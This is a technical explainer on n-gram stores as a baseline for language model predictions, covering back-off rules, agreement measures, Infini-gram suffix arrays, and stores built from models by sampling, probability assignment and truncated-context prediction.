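# N-gram stores as a baseline for explaining language model predictions

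## What is an n-gram store, and what does it mean to predict without computation?

An n-gram store is a table that maps a short run of text to whatever usually follows it. Given "thank you very", it would most likely return "much". Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also predict what comes next in a text. Researchers use n-gram stores as a baseline to measure how much of a model's behaviour a plain table would reproduce.

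### Tokens, n-grams and counts

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Rare words break into smaller pieces that are in the vocabulary, so any text can be represented as tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, define a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. In practice, models assign these probabilities to tokens rather than words, and the list of probabilities for every token in the vocabulary is called the next-token distribution. To generate text, a model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

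An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens: a bigram is a pair, a trigram a run of three. An n-gram model predicts the last token of the run from the n-1 before it and ignores everything earlier. This simplification has the name Markov assumption, after Andrei Markov, who in 1913 used it to predict whether the next letter in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* would be a vowel or a consonant. The probabilities come from counting in a corpus, that is, a body of text:

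P(token | context) = count(context followed by token) / count(context)

Jurafsky and Martin demonstrate this on a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". If the start and end of each sentence count as tokens, the bigram table begins as follows.

| Context | Times seen | What followed, with counts | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| start of sentence | 3 | I (2), Sam (1) | 0.67, 0.33 |
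| I | 3 | am (2), do (1) | 0.67, 0.33 |
| am | 2 | Sam (1), end of sentence (1) | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Sam | 2 | I (1), end of sentence (1) | 0.50, 0.50 |

The seven remaining words occur once each, so each has a single continuation with probability 1. This table is a very small n-gram store. The tokens in each row are the candidate set for that row's context. The context "am" has two candidates, which are equally likely.

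Real stores have the same form. Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The COUNT*, counted runs of up to six tokens across Dolma 3, a corpus for training language models, and their largest table takes up 797 gigabytes. For each context, it lists only the most frequent next tokens and their scores, and it leaves out contexts that occur too rarely. A store's entries can also come from a trained model's outputs instead of a corpus.

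### Back-off

Long contexts narrow down the next token much better than short ones, but most long contexts never occur in any corpus. A realistic vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token contexts and about 2 quadrillion three-token contexts. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a corpus can contain "ruby" and "slippers" but lack "ruby slippers", and that even the web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences. In the three-sentence corpus above, the pair "do I" never occurs, so a trigram store has no row for it and can't return a prediction without some remedy.

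The usual remedy for a missing context is back-off, which drops the oldest token and looks up the rest. "Do I" becomes "I", and the store returns "am" and "do". If the shorter context is missing too, the procedure repeats, if necessary down to the empty context, whose row holds the overall frequency of every token. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, studies n-gram text generators that back off only when the full context has a count of zero, and observes that back-off keeps the output fluent but shortens the generator's memory, so that distinctive prose gives way to generic prose. A baseline store with a nominal n of six may therefore be predicting from only one or two tokens, and on unfamiliar text it often will be.

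There is more than one way to back off. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, uses as his baseline a rule that finds the longest recent stretch of text (up to a set maximum) that occurs in the training data, and takes the counts for that stretch alone. The "stupid backoff" of Magnusson and colleagues, an older method with an established if unflattering name, decides separately for every token w after a context h:

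S(w | h) = count(h followed by w) / count(h), if w ever follows h

S(w | h) = 0.4 × S(w | h without its oldest token), if it never does

After "Sam I", the score of "am" is 1/1 = 1. "Do" never follows "Sam I", but it follows "I" one time in three, so it gets 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.13. The scores add up to more than one, so they are not probabilities. Magnusson and colleagues use them without rescaling.

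The choice of back-off rule can change which token ranks first. Suppose a long context has occurred ten times with ten different continuations, so each scores 0.1. A token that never followed the long context, but follows the shorter one half the time, scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and ranks above all ten. Nguyen's rule would not consider that token. Two stores with identical counts can therefore make different predictions, and any reported match between a store and a model is a match under one particular back-off rule.

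### What a transformer does instead

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer as the dominant architecture for language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, by looking up that token's row in an embedding table. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the network keeps for every position in the text. Each layer adds two contributions to the sum. Attention heads move information between positions. At the current token, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and copies a weighted mix of information from their vectors. A feed-forward layer transforms the vector at each position separately, and researchers often associate this step with the recall of facts. The next layer starts from the new sum, and a large model such as GPT-3 has 96 layers. Finally, the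 readout, or unembedding, converts the last vector into one score per vocabulary token, and a rescaling step turns the scores into the next-token distribution.

Only the first step of this process is a table lookup, but a transformer with no layers does very little else. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) begins its analysis with this case. A transformer with no layers embeds the current token and goes straight to the readout. Nothing from earlier tokens can reach the prediction, so the best it can do is approximate the bigram statistics of its training text, which makes it a bigram table in another format. The same direct path from embedding to readout exists in every deeper transformer, and according to Elhage and colleagues it often seems to help with pairs that general rules of grammar do not cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

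### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between a store and a model is top-1 agreement, the share of positions at which both rank the same token first. Total variation distance compares the full distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities for each token, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. Suppose a model's context is "I" and the store is the small bigram table above.

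| Next token | Store | Model | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| am | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| do | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| think | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Both rank "am" first, so the position counts as an agreement. The total variation distance is half of 0.40, or 0.20, which means that turning one distribution into the other requires moving a fifth of the probability. When tokens tie for first, Nguyen divides the number of top tokens that the two distributions share by the number that are top in either. For example, "Sam" and the end of the sentence tie in the store after "am", so a model that puts "Sam" first would score one half.

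The two measures can conflict. If a store gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and a model gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the distributions are only 0.02 apart but have different top tokens. Conversely, if the store gives a token 0.99 and the model gives it 0.30, they still agree on the top token as long as the model gives every other token less than 0.30. Top-1 agreement is easier to interpret because it concerns the text a reader would see if the model always wrote its most likely token, but it doesn't show how much the probabilities differ.

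Nguyen prefers total variation distance to the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. In the table above, the model gives "think" a probability of 0.20 and the store gives it zero, so the divergence of the model from the store is infinite. A single such token would make an average over thousands of positions infinite, and stores give many tokens zero probability. Nguyen also considered the largest single difference between the two distributions, but when both spread their probability thinly over many tokens, that difference is tiny even if they barely overlap.

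A third measure is the correlation between the log-probabilities that a language model and an n-gram model give to the same words. It shows whether words that are likely according to the n-gram table are also likely according to the language model. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) applies this measure to more than 150,000 words in context, all from sentences absent from the language models' training data. It uses n-gram models with n from 1 to 5, built from counts of each language model's own training text.

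This standard is looser than it may seem, because the correlation uses only the probabilities given to the word that actually came next, not those given to the alternatives. It also doesn't depend on scale, so if the model's log-probability were always exactly double the store's, the correlation would still be 1. At n = 1, the store's prediction is just the word's frequency, so part of any such correlation may reflect only that both the model and the store give common words higher probabilities.

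### Predicting without computation

If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", that answer alone is no evidence that the model does anything more elaborate than look up continuations in a table. The model may have organised knowledge of countries and their capitals, but a reasonably large n-gram store would very probably return "Paris" too, because the word so often follows that phrase. Evidence that the model does more has to come from contexts where the store fails, or from inside the model.

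A match between a model's prediction and an n-gram store's does not show that the model is only looking up n-grams. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent, and comparing a model's predictions with a store's is a behavioural test. A model might have a rich representation of European geography and still agree with the store about Paris. A mismatch does not prove that the model is doing more than lookup either, since the model may be wrong or may agree with a larger store.

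Predicting without computation means only looking up a stored continuation. The procedure matches the end of the text against the stored contexts, tries a shorter ending if nothing matches, and returns what is stored for the matching context. Counting the n-grams in the corpus takes a lot of arithmetic, but that is finished before the text arrives. Adding two numbers from the prompt, or using an earlier paragraph to decide which of two candidates fits better, would count as computation.

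Taken literally, no transformer meets this condition, because it runs all its layers for every token. Predicting "Paris" takes as much arithmetic as predicting a token in the last line of a proof. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, consider this a design flaw. Standard transformers have no built-in lookup operation, so they have to simulate retrieval through computation, and processing a familiar name of several tokens can occupy several early layers. Cheng and colleagues compare this to a compute-intensive reconstruction, at run time, of a static lookup table. The claim that a model predicts without computation must therefore be about the function the model computes, not the arithmetic it performs. A calculator and a printed multiplication table both give 56 for 7 times 8, and their answers are identical across the table's whole range.

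Any function with finitely many inputs can be written as a table. A language model accepts texts up to a certain length, so a table with one row for every possible text would reproduce it perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the model from it. Comparing a model with an n-gram store is informative only because n-gram stores are so restricted. Their contexts are usually short, and their rows are fixed in advance and few enough to come from existing text. Some stores don't limit the length of the context, and the main restriction on these is that the context must have occurred in the corpus.

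Even a perfect match with a restricted store would describe the model's predictions rather than explain them. Nguyen draws this distinction, and his own method illustrates it. He allows many different lookups for the same context. After "the tired dog", one can look up all three tokens, leave out "tired", or let any token stand in its place, and each lookup gives its own distribution. With up to six tokens of context, there are 233 distinct lookups. Nguyen selects the one whose distribution is closest to the model's, which he can only do after seeing the model's distribution. The selected lookup therefore gives an approximate description of each prediction after the fact. An explanation would give reasons why a particular lookup applies, and so would predict in advance when it does. Nguyen says explicitly that his rules do not do this. Choosing in hindsight may also make the match look better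 than it is, since one of 233 lookups may come close to the model's distribution by luck.

A single store with a fixed back-off rule does better here because its answer is settled before the model runs, so agreement is a successful forecast. It predicts the model's output but does not explain how the model produces it. Michaelov and colleagues stress that neural models learn representations that let them generalise, whereas n-gram models only store counts, yet the two can assign highly correlated probabilities. Riis treats n-grams as an idealised case that can be solved exactly, and does not suggest that transformers literally work that way. Finding out whether a model's weights contain anything like a table requires examining the weights and intervening on them.

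## How is a store built from a corpus, and how well does it predict text?

A corpus-built store is an n-gram store made by counting n-grams in text, ideally the training text of the model under study. Its main weakness is sparsity, meaning that even the largest corpus does not contain most long contexts.

### Sparsity

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^5 different 5-grams, or about 3 × 10^23, but a corpus of a trillion tokens can contain at most a trillion of them.

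| n | Possible n-grams | Largest share that a trillion tokens could contain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 billion | all |
| 3 | 125 trillion | 1 in 125 |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10^18 | 1 in 6.25 million |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 in 312 billion |

Most of these combinations are gibberish, so the table overstates the problem. A store needs only the contexts that appear in real text, and the short ones usually occur in the corpus. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) searched 360 billion tokens of the Pile, an open corpus for training language models, for contexts taken from other documents. For over 90% of the tokens in those documents, the preceding four tokens occurred in the corpus. The longest matching context had a median length of six tokens.

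Even a context that occurs in the corpus may occur too rarely to give good probabilities. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, counted n-grams in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their training set had 529 million tokens, and 60% of the 8-grams in it appeared only once. If a seven-token context has occurred once, its row contains only the token that followed it, with probability 1, even if ten other tokens could have followed just as well. Back-off doesn't correct this, because it is used only when a row is missing.

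Storage is another limit. According to Liu and colleagues, a full table of 5-grams for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes, and the size grows almost exponentially with n. This is why most large stores stopped at n = 5 and many kept only frequent n-grams.

### Stupid back-off

Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google introduced stupid back-off in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007). They counted up to 300 billion n-grams in up to 2 trillion tokens. The method multiplies a continuation's relative frequency by 0.4 for each token dropped from the context, so a continuation found only after dropping three tokens keeps 0.4^3, or 6.4%, of its relative frequency.

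Kneser–Ney smoothing, one of the more careful methods, takes a little probability from the continuations that have occurred and gives it to the others, so the probabilities still add up to one. Brants and colleagues found that their rule, which takes less computation, approached the quality of Kneser–Ney smoothing as training data increased.

### Looking up contexts of any length

Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu and colleagues built, stores the corpus and an index called a suffix array instead of a table of n-grams. It counts each n-gram when a user queries it, so the store has no fixed n.

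A suffix of a text is everything from some position to the end. A suffix array sorts all the suffixes alphabetically and lists their starting positions in that order. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with the string "aabaca". If each letter is a token, the array is the middle column of this table.

| Rank | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 1 | aabaca |
| 3 | 2 | abaca |
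| 4 | 4 | aca |
| 5 | 3 | baca |
| 6 | 5 | ca |

Because the list is in alphabetical order, suffixes that begin with the same string are next to each other. To count a string, the engine finds the first and last suffixes that begin with it by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, so it doesn't have to read through the corpus.

Suppose the context is "cba" and the store has to predict the next letter.

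1. The engine searches for "cba". No suffix begins with it, so the count is zero.
2. It drops the oldest letter and searches for "ba". One suffix begins with it, at rank 5, so the count is one. This is the longest ending of the context that occurs in the corpus.
3. It reads off what follows. The suffix is "baca", so the next letter is "c". The store predicts "c" with probability 1/1 = 1.

A bigram store would have looked up only "a", which begins the suffixes at ranks 1 to 4. It would have given "a", "b", "c" and the end of the text a probability of one quarter each. The longer match is much more specific, but it is based on a single occurrence.

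Lookups in a real corpus work the same way. In one of the trillion-token corpora that Liu and colleagues indexed, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occurs 42 times, and the next token is always "Approach", which completes the title of a well-known textbook. The engine can find the longest match without trying every length, because if a string of 20 tokens occurs in the corpus, so do all its shorter endings. It can keep doubling the length until a search fails and then narrow down the exact limit.

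The index uses 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its entry in the suffix array. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index is about 10 terabytes, and building it took two days on one machine with 128 processors. Counting an n-gram takes about 20 milliseconds, whether it has 5 tokens or 1,000, and computing a full next-token distribution takes about 180 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues indexed four corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. They estimate that a conventional table with the same contents would need at least 2 quadrillion rows.

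Infini-gram backs off by the same rule as Nguyen's baseline, but without a maximum length. All its probabilities for a context come from the same row, so they add up to one. The disadvantage is that it uses a long context that occurs only once even when a slightly shorter one occurs thousands of times.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a later version with a much smaller index. It replaces the suffix array with an FM-index, a compressed structure that is common in genetics. The FM-index stores a reordered, compressed copy of the text and only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, and it recomputes the other entries when a query needs them. The index is 44% of the size of the text, or about 7% of the size of a standard suffix array. Xu and colleagues used it to index 46 terabytes, including the Pile and three crawls of the web from early 2025. However, queries are slower.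 Counting a short string takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting a string of 1,000 bytes can take 25 seconds. The system counts strings and retrieves the documents that contain them, but it has no query that returns a next-token distribution, so it is more useful for checking what a corpus contains than for predicting text.

### Accuracy on human-written text

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested their store on 50 documents from each domain in the Pile's validation set, such as Wikipedia, emails and program code. They counted a prediction as correct if the store gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5. This slightly understates how often the store's top token was right, because a token can rank first with a probability of 0.5 or less.

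| Tokens tested | Correct |
|---|---|
| All tokens, 5-gram store | 29% |
| All tokens, longest match | 47% |
| Tokens with a match of 15 tokens or more | over 75% |
| Tokens for which the corpus has only one continuation | 75% |
| Tokens with only one continuation and a match of 13 tokens or more | over 80% |

Both stores came from the same text, so the increase from 29% to 47% is due to the longer contexts. Accuracy depended little on how often the longest match had occurred in the corpus. More than half of all tokens had only one continuation in the corpus, and three quarters of those continuations were correct.

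The store was good at completing long words made of several tokens, such as "hippopotamus", as well as common phrases and names like "Trinity College". It was poor at recalling facts, for example when predicting the first token of a name. After "educated at Tr", a short context is enough to predict the rest of the name, but predicting "Tr" itself depends on who the text is about.

Some of the accuracy may come from copied text. Liu and colleagues removed a training document if at least 80% of its 13-grams also appeared in the test documents. This removes duplicates but leaves shorter quotations, licence notices and other boilerplate. It is debatable whether this is a flaw, since people do quote and reuse text, and a language model also benefits from it. But overlap is a serious problem for tests of knowledge or reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that up to 40% of the test entries in SQuAD,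 a reading comprehension benchmark, overlapped heavily with web crawls. A store built from such a crawl could complete those passages without understanding them.

### Perplexity and agreement with neural models

The best-known number from *Infini-gram* is a 73% reduction in perplexity, which came from combining the store with a neural model. Perplexity measures a predictor's uncertainty. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and 1 is perfect. The store alone has infinite perplexity because it sometimes gives the actual next token zero probability, so Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the store's probabilities and the neural model's.

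The 73% is the best case. It comes from testing a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters and trained only on public-domain text, on Enron emails. Adding the store lowered perplexity from 15.71 to 4.85, which is 73% of the distance to a perplexity of 1. The Pile contains other Enron emails, so the store had relevant text that the model lacked. For Llama-2 70B, a much stronger model at the time, perplexity fell from 4.65 to 3.95, a gain of 19% on the same measure. On Wikipedia articles newer than the store's corpus, a simple average improved the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 by 0 to 6%. The store's contribution depends heavily on how much relevant text it has that was missing from the model's training data.

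Liu and colleagues also found that the store was generally right more often about tokens to which Llama-2 gave a high probability. But even among tokens to which Llama-2 gave a very low probability, the store was right more than 20% of the time, and about 50% of the time when the corpus contained only one continuation of the preceding text. These correct predictions are presumably cases such as rare names and fixed passages that Llama-2 had not memorised.

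In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave neural models the first 50 tokens of a document, let them write the rest, and checked how often the store predicted what they wrote. Overall, the store predicted the models' text about as well as human text. When a model always writes its most likely token, this check comes close to measuring top-1 agreement, but only on text the model itself wrote. Such text also had longer matches in the corpus than human text. Text from larger models had slightly longer matches and higher agreement, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that larger models memorise more.

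When models always wrote their most likely token, agreement did not rise steadily with the length of the match. For Llama-2 7B, it dropped sharply at regular intervals, when the match was 19, 23, 27 and 31 tokens long. Liu and colleagues suspect that the way transformers encode positions causes this, but they did not test it.

### Too little context or poor estimates?

A store can predict badly because its context is too short, or because its counts are a poor guide to what follows that context. To separate the two, let H(k) be the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach with the last k tokens. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, measured here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With unlimited context, the lowest possible loss is H(∞). The shortfall of a store that uses k tokens is then the sum of two parts:

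loss − H(∞) = [H(k) − H(∞)] + [loss − H(k)]

The first bracket is the extra loss from too little context, and the second is the extra loss from poor estimates. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use a similar split to explain how the loss of neural models falls with more training data. They find that the extra loss from too little context shrinks slowly, roughly as k^−0.325 for TinyStories and k^−0.265 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. At these rates, doubling the context removes about a fifth of the remaining extra loss.

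Counting can't measure H(k) beyond short contexts, because most long contexts occur too rarely. Cagnetta and colleagues train transformers on increasing amounts of data and use their loss at each context length as an upper bound on H(k), which settles as the data grows. Das and colleagues use the same kind of estimate. GPT-2-style transformers, Llama-style transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, give nearly the same values for contexts of up to 31 tokens, so the estimate is probably close to the true minimum. If it is still too high, the stores' estimates are even worse than they appear.

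Das and colleagues compared many kinds of predictor on TinyStories and gave each exactly n−1 tokens of context. One was their own tree-gram, a trained network rather than a table. It combines neighbouring tokens, then neighbouring combinations, and so on up a tree until it has used the whole context.

| Predictor | Loss as n increases |
|---|---|
| Raw and smoothed counts (n = 2 to 8) | Level with the tree-gram at small n, higher after that |
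| Infini-gram averaged with single-token frequencies | Falls until n = 4, then rises and levels off |
| Infini-gram averaged with a neural language model | Falls, then levels off by about n = 8 |
| Tree-gram | Falls up to n = 32, level with the deep networks until about n = 8 |
| Deep transformers and Mamba | Falls up to n = 32, lowest of all at long contexts |

At small n, the counts predict about as well as anything could with so little context, so almost the entire shortfall comes from the missing context. From about n = 5, transformers given the same few tokens keep improving as n grows, while infini-gram with single-token frequencies gets worse. The store already has the additional tokens but can't make good use of them, so more context would not fix this.

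Das and colleagues also tested tensor networks, which compress the table of n-gram probabilities into a smaller set of numbers. With the same number of parameters, the best of these had a loss 0.19 nats higher than the tree-gram's at n = 3 and 0.95 nats higher at n = 32. The tree-gram's validation loss at n = 32 was about 1.85 nats. A 12-layer transformer with a 128-token window reached 1.24 nats, partly because it had more context.

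Longer matches raised accuracy on the Pile but increased the loss on TinyStories. This may be because the corpora differ, the Pile store had almost 700 times as much text, and accuracy and loss measure different things. A long match with a count of one gives all its probability to one token, which greatly increases the loss when that token is wrong. Suppose a store has one candidate for each context and is right 75% of the time. We average its predictions with single-token frequencies, giving the store a weight of 0.75, and the frequencies give the actual token a probability of 0.001 whenever the store is wrong. The loss is then 8.3 nats on each miss and about 2.3 nats on average. A predictor that gave the actual token a probability of just 0.10 every time would have the same average loss.

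The comparison is not entirely even, because the deep networks went through the training text several times and processed about six times as many tokens as the tree-grams, although counting the same text again would not change a store's probabilities. TinyStories is also small and artificial. With a larger corpus, long contexts would recur more often, and infini-gram would probably stop improving at a later point.

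Still, there is a general reason to expect it. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, and a store has to learn about each one separately. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, the amount of text a deep network needs before it can use tokens at a distance of n grows only as a power of n. They expect n-gram models to learn less efficiently.

### What a corpus-built store can represent

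A store built from a corpus can represent any continuation that follows an exact string in that corpus. This covers much ordinary text, including idioms, names, quotations and boilerplate. Its predictions are easy to trace because the suffix array points to every place in the corpus where the string occurs.

An n-gram store can't represent similarity between contexts. "The dog chased its" and "the puppy chased its" are separate rows, and a thousand occurrences of one add nothing to the other. It also can't skip over an unfamiliar word. If no document in the corpus contains "Zebediah told me", the longest match for "The capital of France, as Zebediah told me, is" begins after the name. The store has to predict from "told me, is" or less, so "France" can't affect the answer, even though the context has no length limit.

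A corpus-built store also depends on access to the model's training text. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two older open models, suited Liu and colleagues' experiments because they were trained on the Pile. Llama-2's training data is unknown. The Pile store agreed less with text from Llama-2 than with text from GPT-Neo and GPT-J, and Liu and colleagues think this is probably because the training data differs. Low agreement is therefore hard to interpret when a model's training text is secret, since the store may contain the wrong text. A larger index of the public web would help, but it would still lack any private, licensed or machine-generated text that the developer used.

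## How is a store captured from the model itself?

A model-captured store takes its entries from a trained model instead of a corpus, so researchers can build one even if the model's training text is secret. There are four main ways to fill it.

| Method | What an entry records |
|---|---|
| Sampling-based approximation | What follows the context in text that the model wrote |
| Probability-based approximation | The model's own probability for the last word of an n-gram from a corpus |
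| Truncated-context prediction | What the model predicts when the context is its whole input |
| Jet n-grams | A score calculated from part of the model's weights |

### Replacing slow models with tables

Sampling-based and probability-based approximation come from speech recognition and phone keyboards, where engineers needed a table to replace neural models that were too slow. On a phone keyboard, a key press should produce a visible response within about 20 milliseconds, and the language model typically takes up no more than 10 megabytes (Chen, Suresh and colleagues, 2019, *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models*). N-gram tables can meet both limits, but the best text for filling them is what people type on their phones, which is private.

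To solve this, they trained a small neural model on the phones themselves. Each phone sent a server its changes to the model's parameters but kept the typed text, and the server converted the finished model into an n-gram table. In a live test in American English, the captured table's top prediction was correct 10.5% of the time, compared with 10.0% for a table counted from centrally stored logs. In Brazilian Portuguese, the figures were 9.7% and 8.6%. The two tables came from different text, so these gains don't show that capturing a table is better than counting one.

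### Sampling text and counting it

The basic procedure treats the model as a source of new text.

1. The model writes a large number of sentences, drawing each token at random from its next-token distribution.
2. A program counts the n-grams in these sentences.
3. The counts become a store with smoothing or back-off, as they would for any other corpus.

A store built by counting n-grams in text sampled from the model has the same sparsity problem as a corpus-built one, because a rare continuation may never appear in the sample. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it draws one, but plain counting discards these probabilities. Suresh, Roark and colleagues (2021) use them in *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata*.

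A weighted finite automaton is a set of states connected by arrows, each of which carries a token and a probability. An n-gram store can take this form, with one state for each context and one arrow for each candidate. From the state "thank you", an arrow labelled "very" leads to the state "you very". Back-off becomes an arrow called a failure transition, which leads to a shorter context and applies only if no other arrow carries the required token. Suresh and colleagues call the states and arrows without their probabilities the topology. They fix a topology and look for the probabilities that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the automaton. The divergence is finite as long as the automaton can produce every text that the model can, and back-off to single tokens makes this condition easy to meet.

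If there are no failure transitions, the best probabilities have a simple formula:

P(token | context) = C(token, context) / C(context)

C(token, context) is the sum of the probabilities that the model gave to the token at every place in the sampled text where the context occurs, whether or not the model drew that token. C(context) is the number of those places. Chen, Suresh and colleagues explain the method with the bigram "New York". If the model writes "New" three times, C("York", "New") is the sum of the three probabilities it gave to "York" as the next token, and C("New") is 3.

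| Text so far | Model's probability for "York" |
|---|---|
| She flew to New | 0.70 |
| The mayor of New | 0.79 |
| Happy New | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.50 |

The entry for "York" after "New" is 1.50 / 3 = 0.50. Plain counting of three sentences could only give 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

With enough samples, each row is the model's average prediction over all the longer texts that end in that context, weighted by how often the model would write them. No other probabilities for the same rows have a lower divergence from the model. But the average can be far from every individual prediction. In the example, the model never gives "York" a probability near 0.50, because the earlier words always make clear whether the text is about a city or a holiday.

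Failure transitions complicate the calculation because changing a short context's row also changes the predictions of every longer context that backs off to it. There is no general formula, so Suresh and colleagues improve the probabilities in repeated steps. This procedure could stop before reaching the best solution, but in a simple test, they converted an n-gram model to an automaton with the same topology, and the copy had the same perplexity as the original.

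They then captured stores from an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time. They trained it on 132 million words of broadcast news. Each store in the table below has about 2 million n-grams of up to three words, and the captured stores use 32 million samples.

| Predictor | Perplexity on new text |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 60.5 |
| Store counted from the training text | 144.4 |
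| Store counted from the LSTM's samples | 151.8 |
| Store with the LSTM's probabilities, topology from its samples | 143.9 |
| Store with the LSTM's probabilities, topology from the training text | 140.8 |

Simply counting the samples gave a worse store than counting the training text. Using the LSTM's probabilities gave a slightly better store, but its perplexity was still more than twice the LSTM's.

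To find out why, Suresh and colleagues fitted the probabilities directly to the test text. With the topology from the training text, this still gave a perplexity of 121.1, so better probabilities could not have closed most of the gap. They also built a topology of 11 million n-grams from the trigrams in the test text and filled it with the LSTM's probabilities, which gave a perplexity of 81. Nobody could build that store in advance, but the result suggests that most of the loss came from which n-grams the store contained.

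### Assigning probabilities to listed n-grams

Probability-based approximation starts from an existing corpus. A program lists the n-grams in the corpus, runs the model over it, and records the model's probability for each word given the whole sentence so far. If an n-gram occurs several times, the program averages the probabilities. If the model splits a word into pieces, the program multiplies the probabilities of the pieces. For example, if "slip" has a probability of 0.2 and "pers" has a probability of 0.9 after "slip", "slippers" gets 0.18.

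Krishnan, Alabi and Klakow (2023), in *On the N-gram Approximation of Pre-trained Language Models*, compared this method with sampling. They further trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on eight small collections of text, which covered air traffic control, broadcast news and six kinds of customer call. For the sampled stores, they generated 100 times as much text from GPT-2 as each collection contained and counted n-grams of up to three words.

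| Text | GPT-2 | Sampled store | Store with assigned probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast news | 189.9 | 369.9 | 632.9 |
| Air traffic control | 25.0 | 47.0 | 80.0 |
| Music | 11.6 | 35.2 | 57.8 |
| Movies | 13.5 | 27.9 | 49.9 |
| Restaurant search | 13.3 | 28.4 | 46.6 |
| Sports | 12.8 | 13.5 | 30.7 |
| Food ordering | 10.0 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Flights | 7.2 | 17.8 | 18.1 |

These perplexities are on new text, and the sampled store's is lower than the other store's in all eight cases. The GPT-2 values for sports and food ordering look doubtful and may be copying errors, because the same two numbers (12.77 and 9.96 before rounding) appear in another of the paper's comparisons as perplexities of the sampled stores. In the other six cases, the sampled store's perplexity is 1.9 to 3.1 times GPT-2's, and the other store's is 2.5 to 5.0 times GPT-2's. GPT-2's values are also approximate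 because it predicts pieces of words.

Krishnan and colleagues found that assigning probabilities gave the shorter n-grams too much weight, and they attribute this to the way long and short n-grams share probability. The averaging may also contribute, because the program records a probability for "York" only where "York" actually follows in the corpus, and those tend to be the places where "York" was likely. If "Happy New" continues with "Year", for instance, the program records no probability for "York". In the example above, that would give an average of about 0.75 instead of 0.50.

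With a shared vocabulary, the sampled stores had lower perplexity than stores counted from the original text on four collections and higher perplexity on the other four. Combining the two kinds of store reduced perplexity by 15% on average compared with the counted store alone, so each contained useful information that the other lacked. The sampled store had its greatest advantage when the collection was very small. With fewer than 100 training examples, its perplexity on broadcast news and customer calls was several times lower than the counted store's, probably because GPT-2 had already been trained on a great deal of other text. That earlier training didn't help with air traffic control, whose unusual grammar was hard for GPT-2 to learn.

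All these experiments measure how well a store predicts text written or spoken by people. A store can do this well and still disagree with the model, so its perplexity is only indirect evidence of how much of the model's behaviour it reproduces.

### Feeding the model only the last few tokens

Truncated-context prediction is more direct. It runs the model on only the last k tokens of a text, for a chosen k, and records the model's next-token distribution as the store's row for that context.

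*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) describes an efficient way to collect a model's predictions for many context lengths. A language model makes a prediction after every token of its input, so a single run yields several entries. For example, if the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the maximum length is three tokens, running the model on "the cat sat" yields entries for "the", "the cat" and "the cat sat".

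| Segment given to the model | Contexts for which it gives a prediction |
|---|---|
| the cat sat | "the", "the cat", "the cat sat" |
| cat sat on | "cat", "cat sat", "cat sat on" |
| sat on the | "sat", "sat on", "sat on the" |

These three runs give predictions for what follows "sat" from one, two and three tokens of context. Sliding the segment along the rest of the text, with one run per position, completes the table. Unlike ordinary text generation, the procedure can't reuse earlier calculations, because the first token of the segment changes every time.

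Such a table shows how much context a prediction needs. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) defines a text's minimal context length as the length of its shortest ending from which the model ranks the actual next token first, with confidence above a set threshold. The definition covers only texts for which the model predicts the next token correctly and confidently, so it doesn't show how much context the model's mistakes depend on.

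A complete store is practical only for very short contexts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, filling every one-token row takes 50,000 model runs, but filling every two-token row takes 2.5 billion. For longer contexts, it makes more sense to compute rows only when a text requires them.

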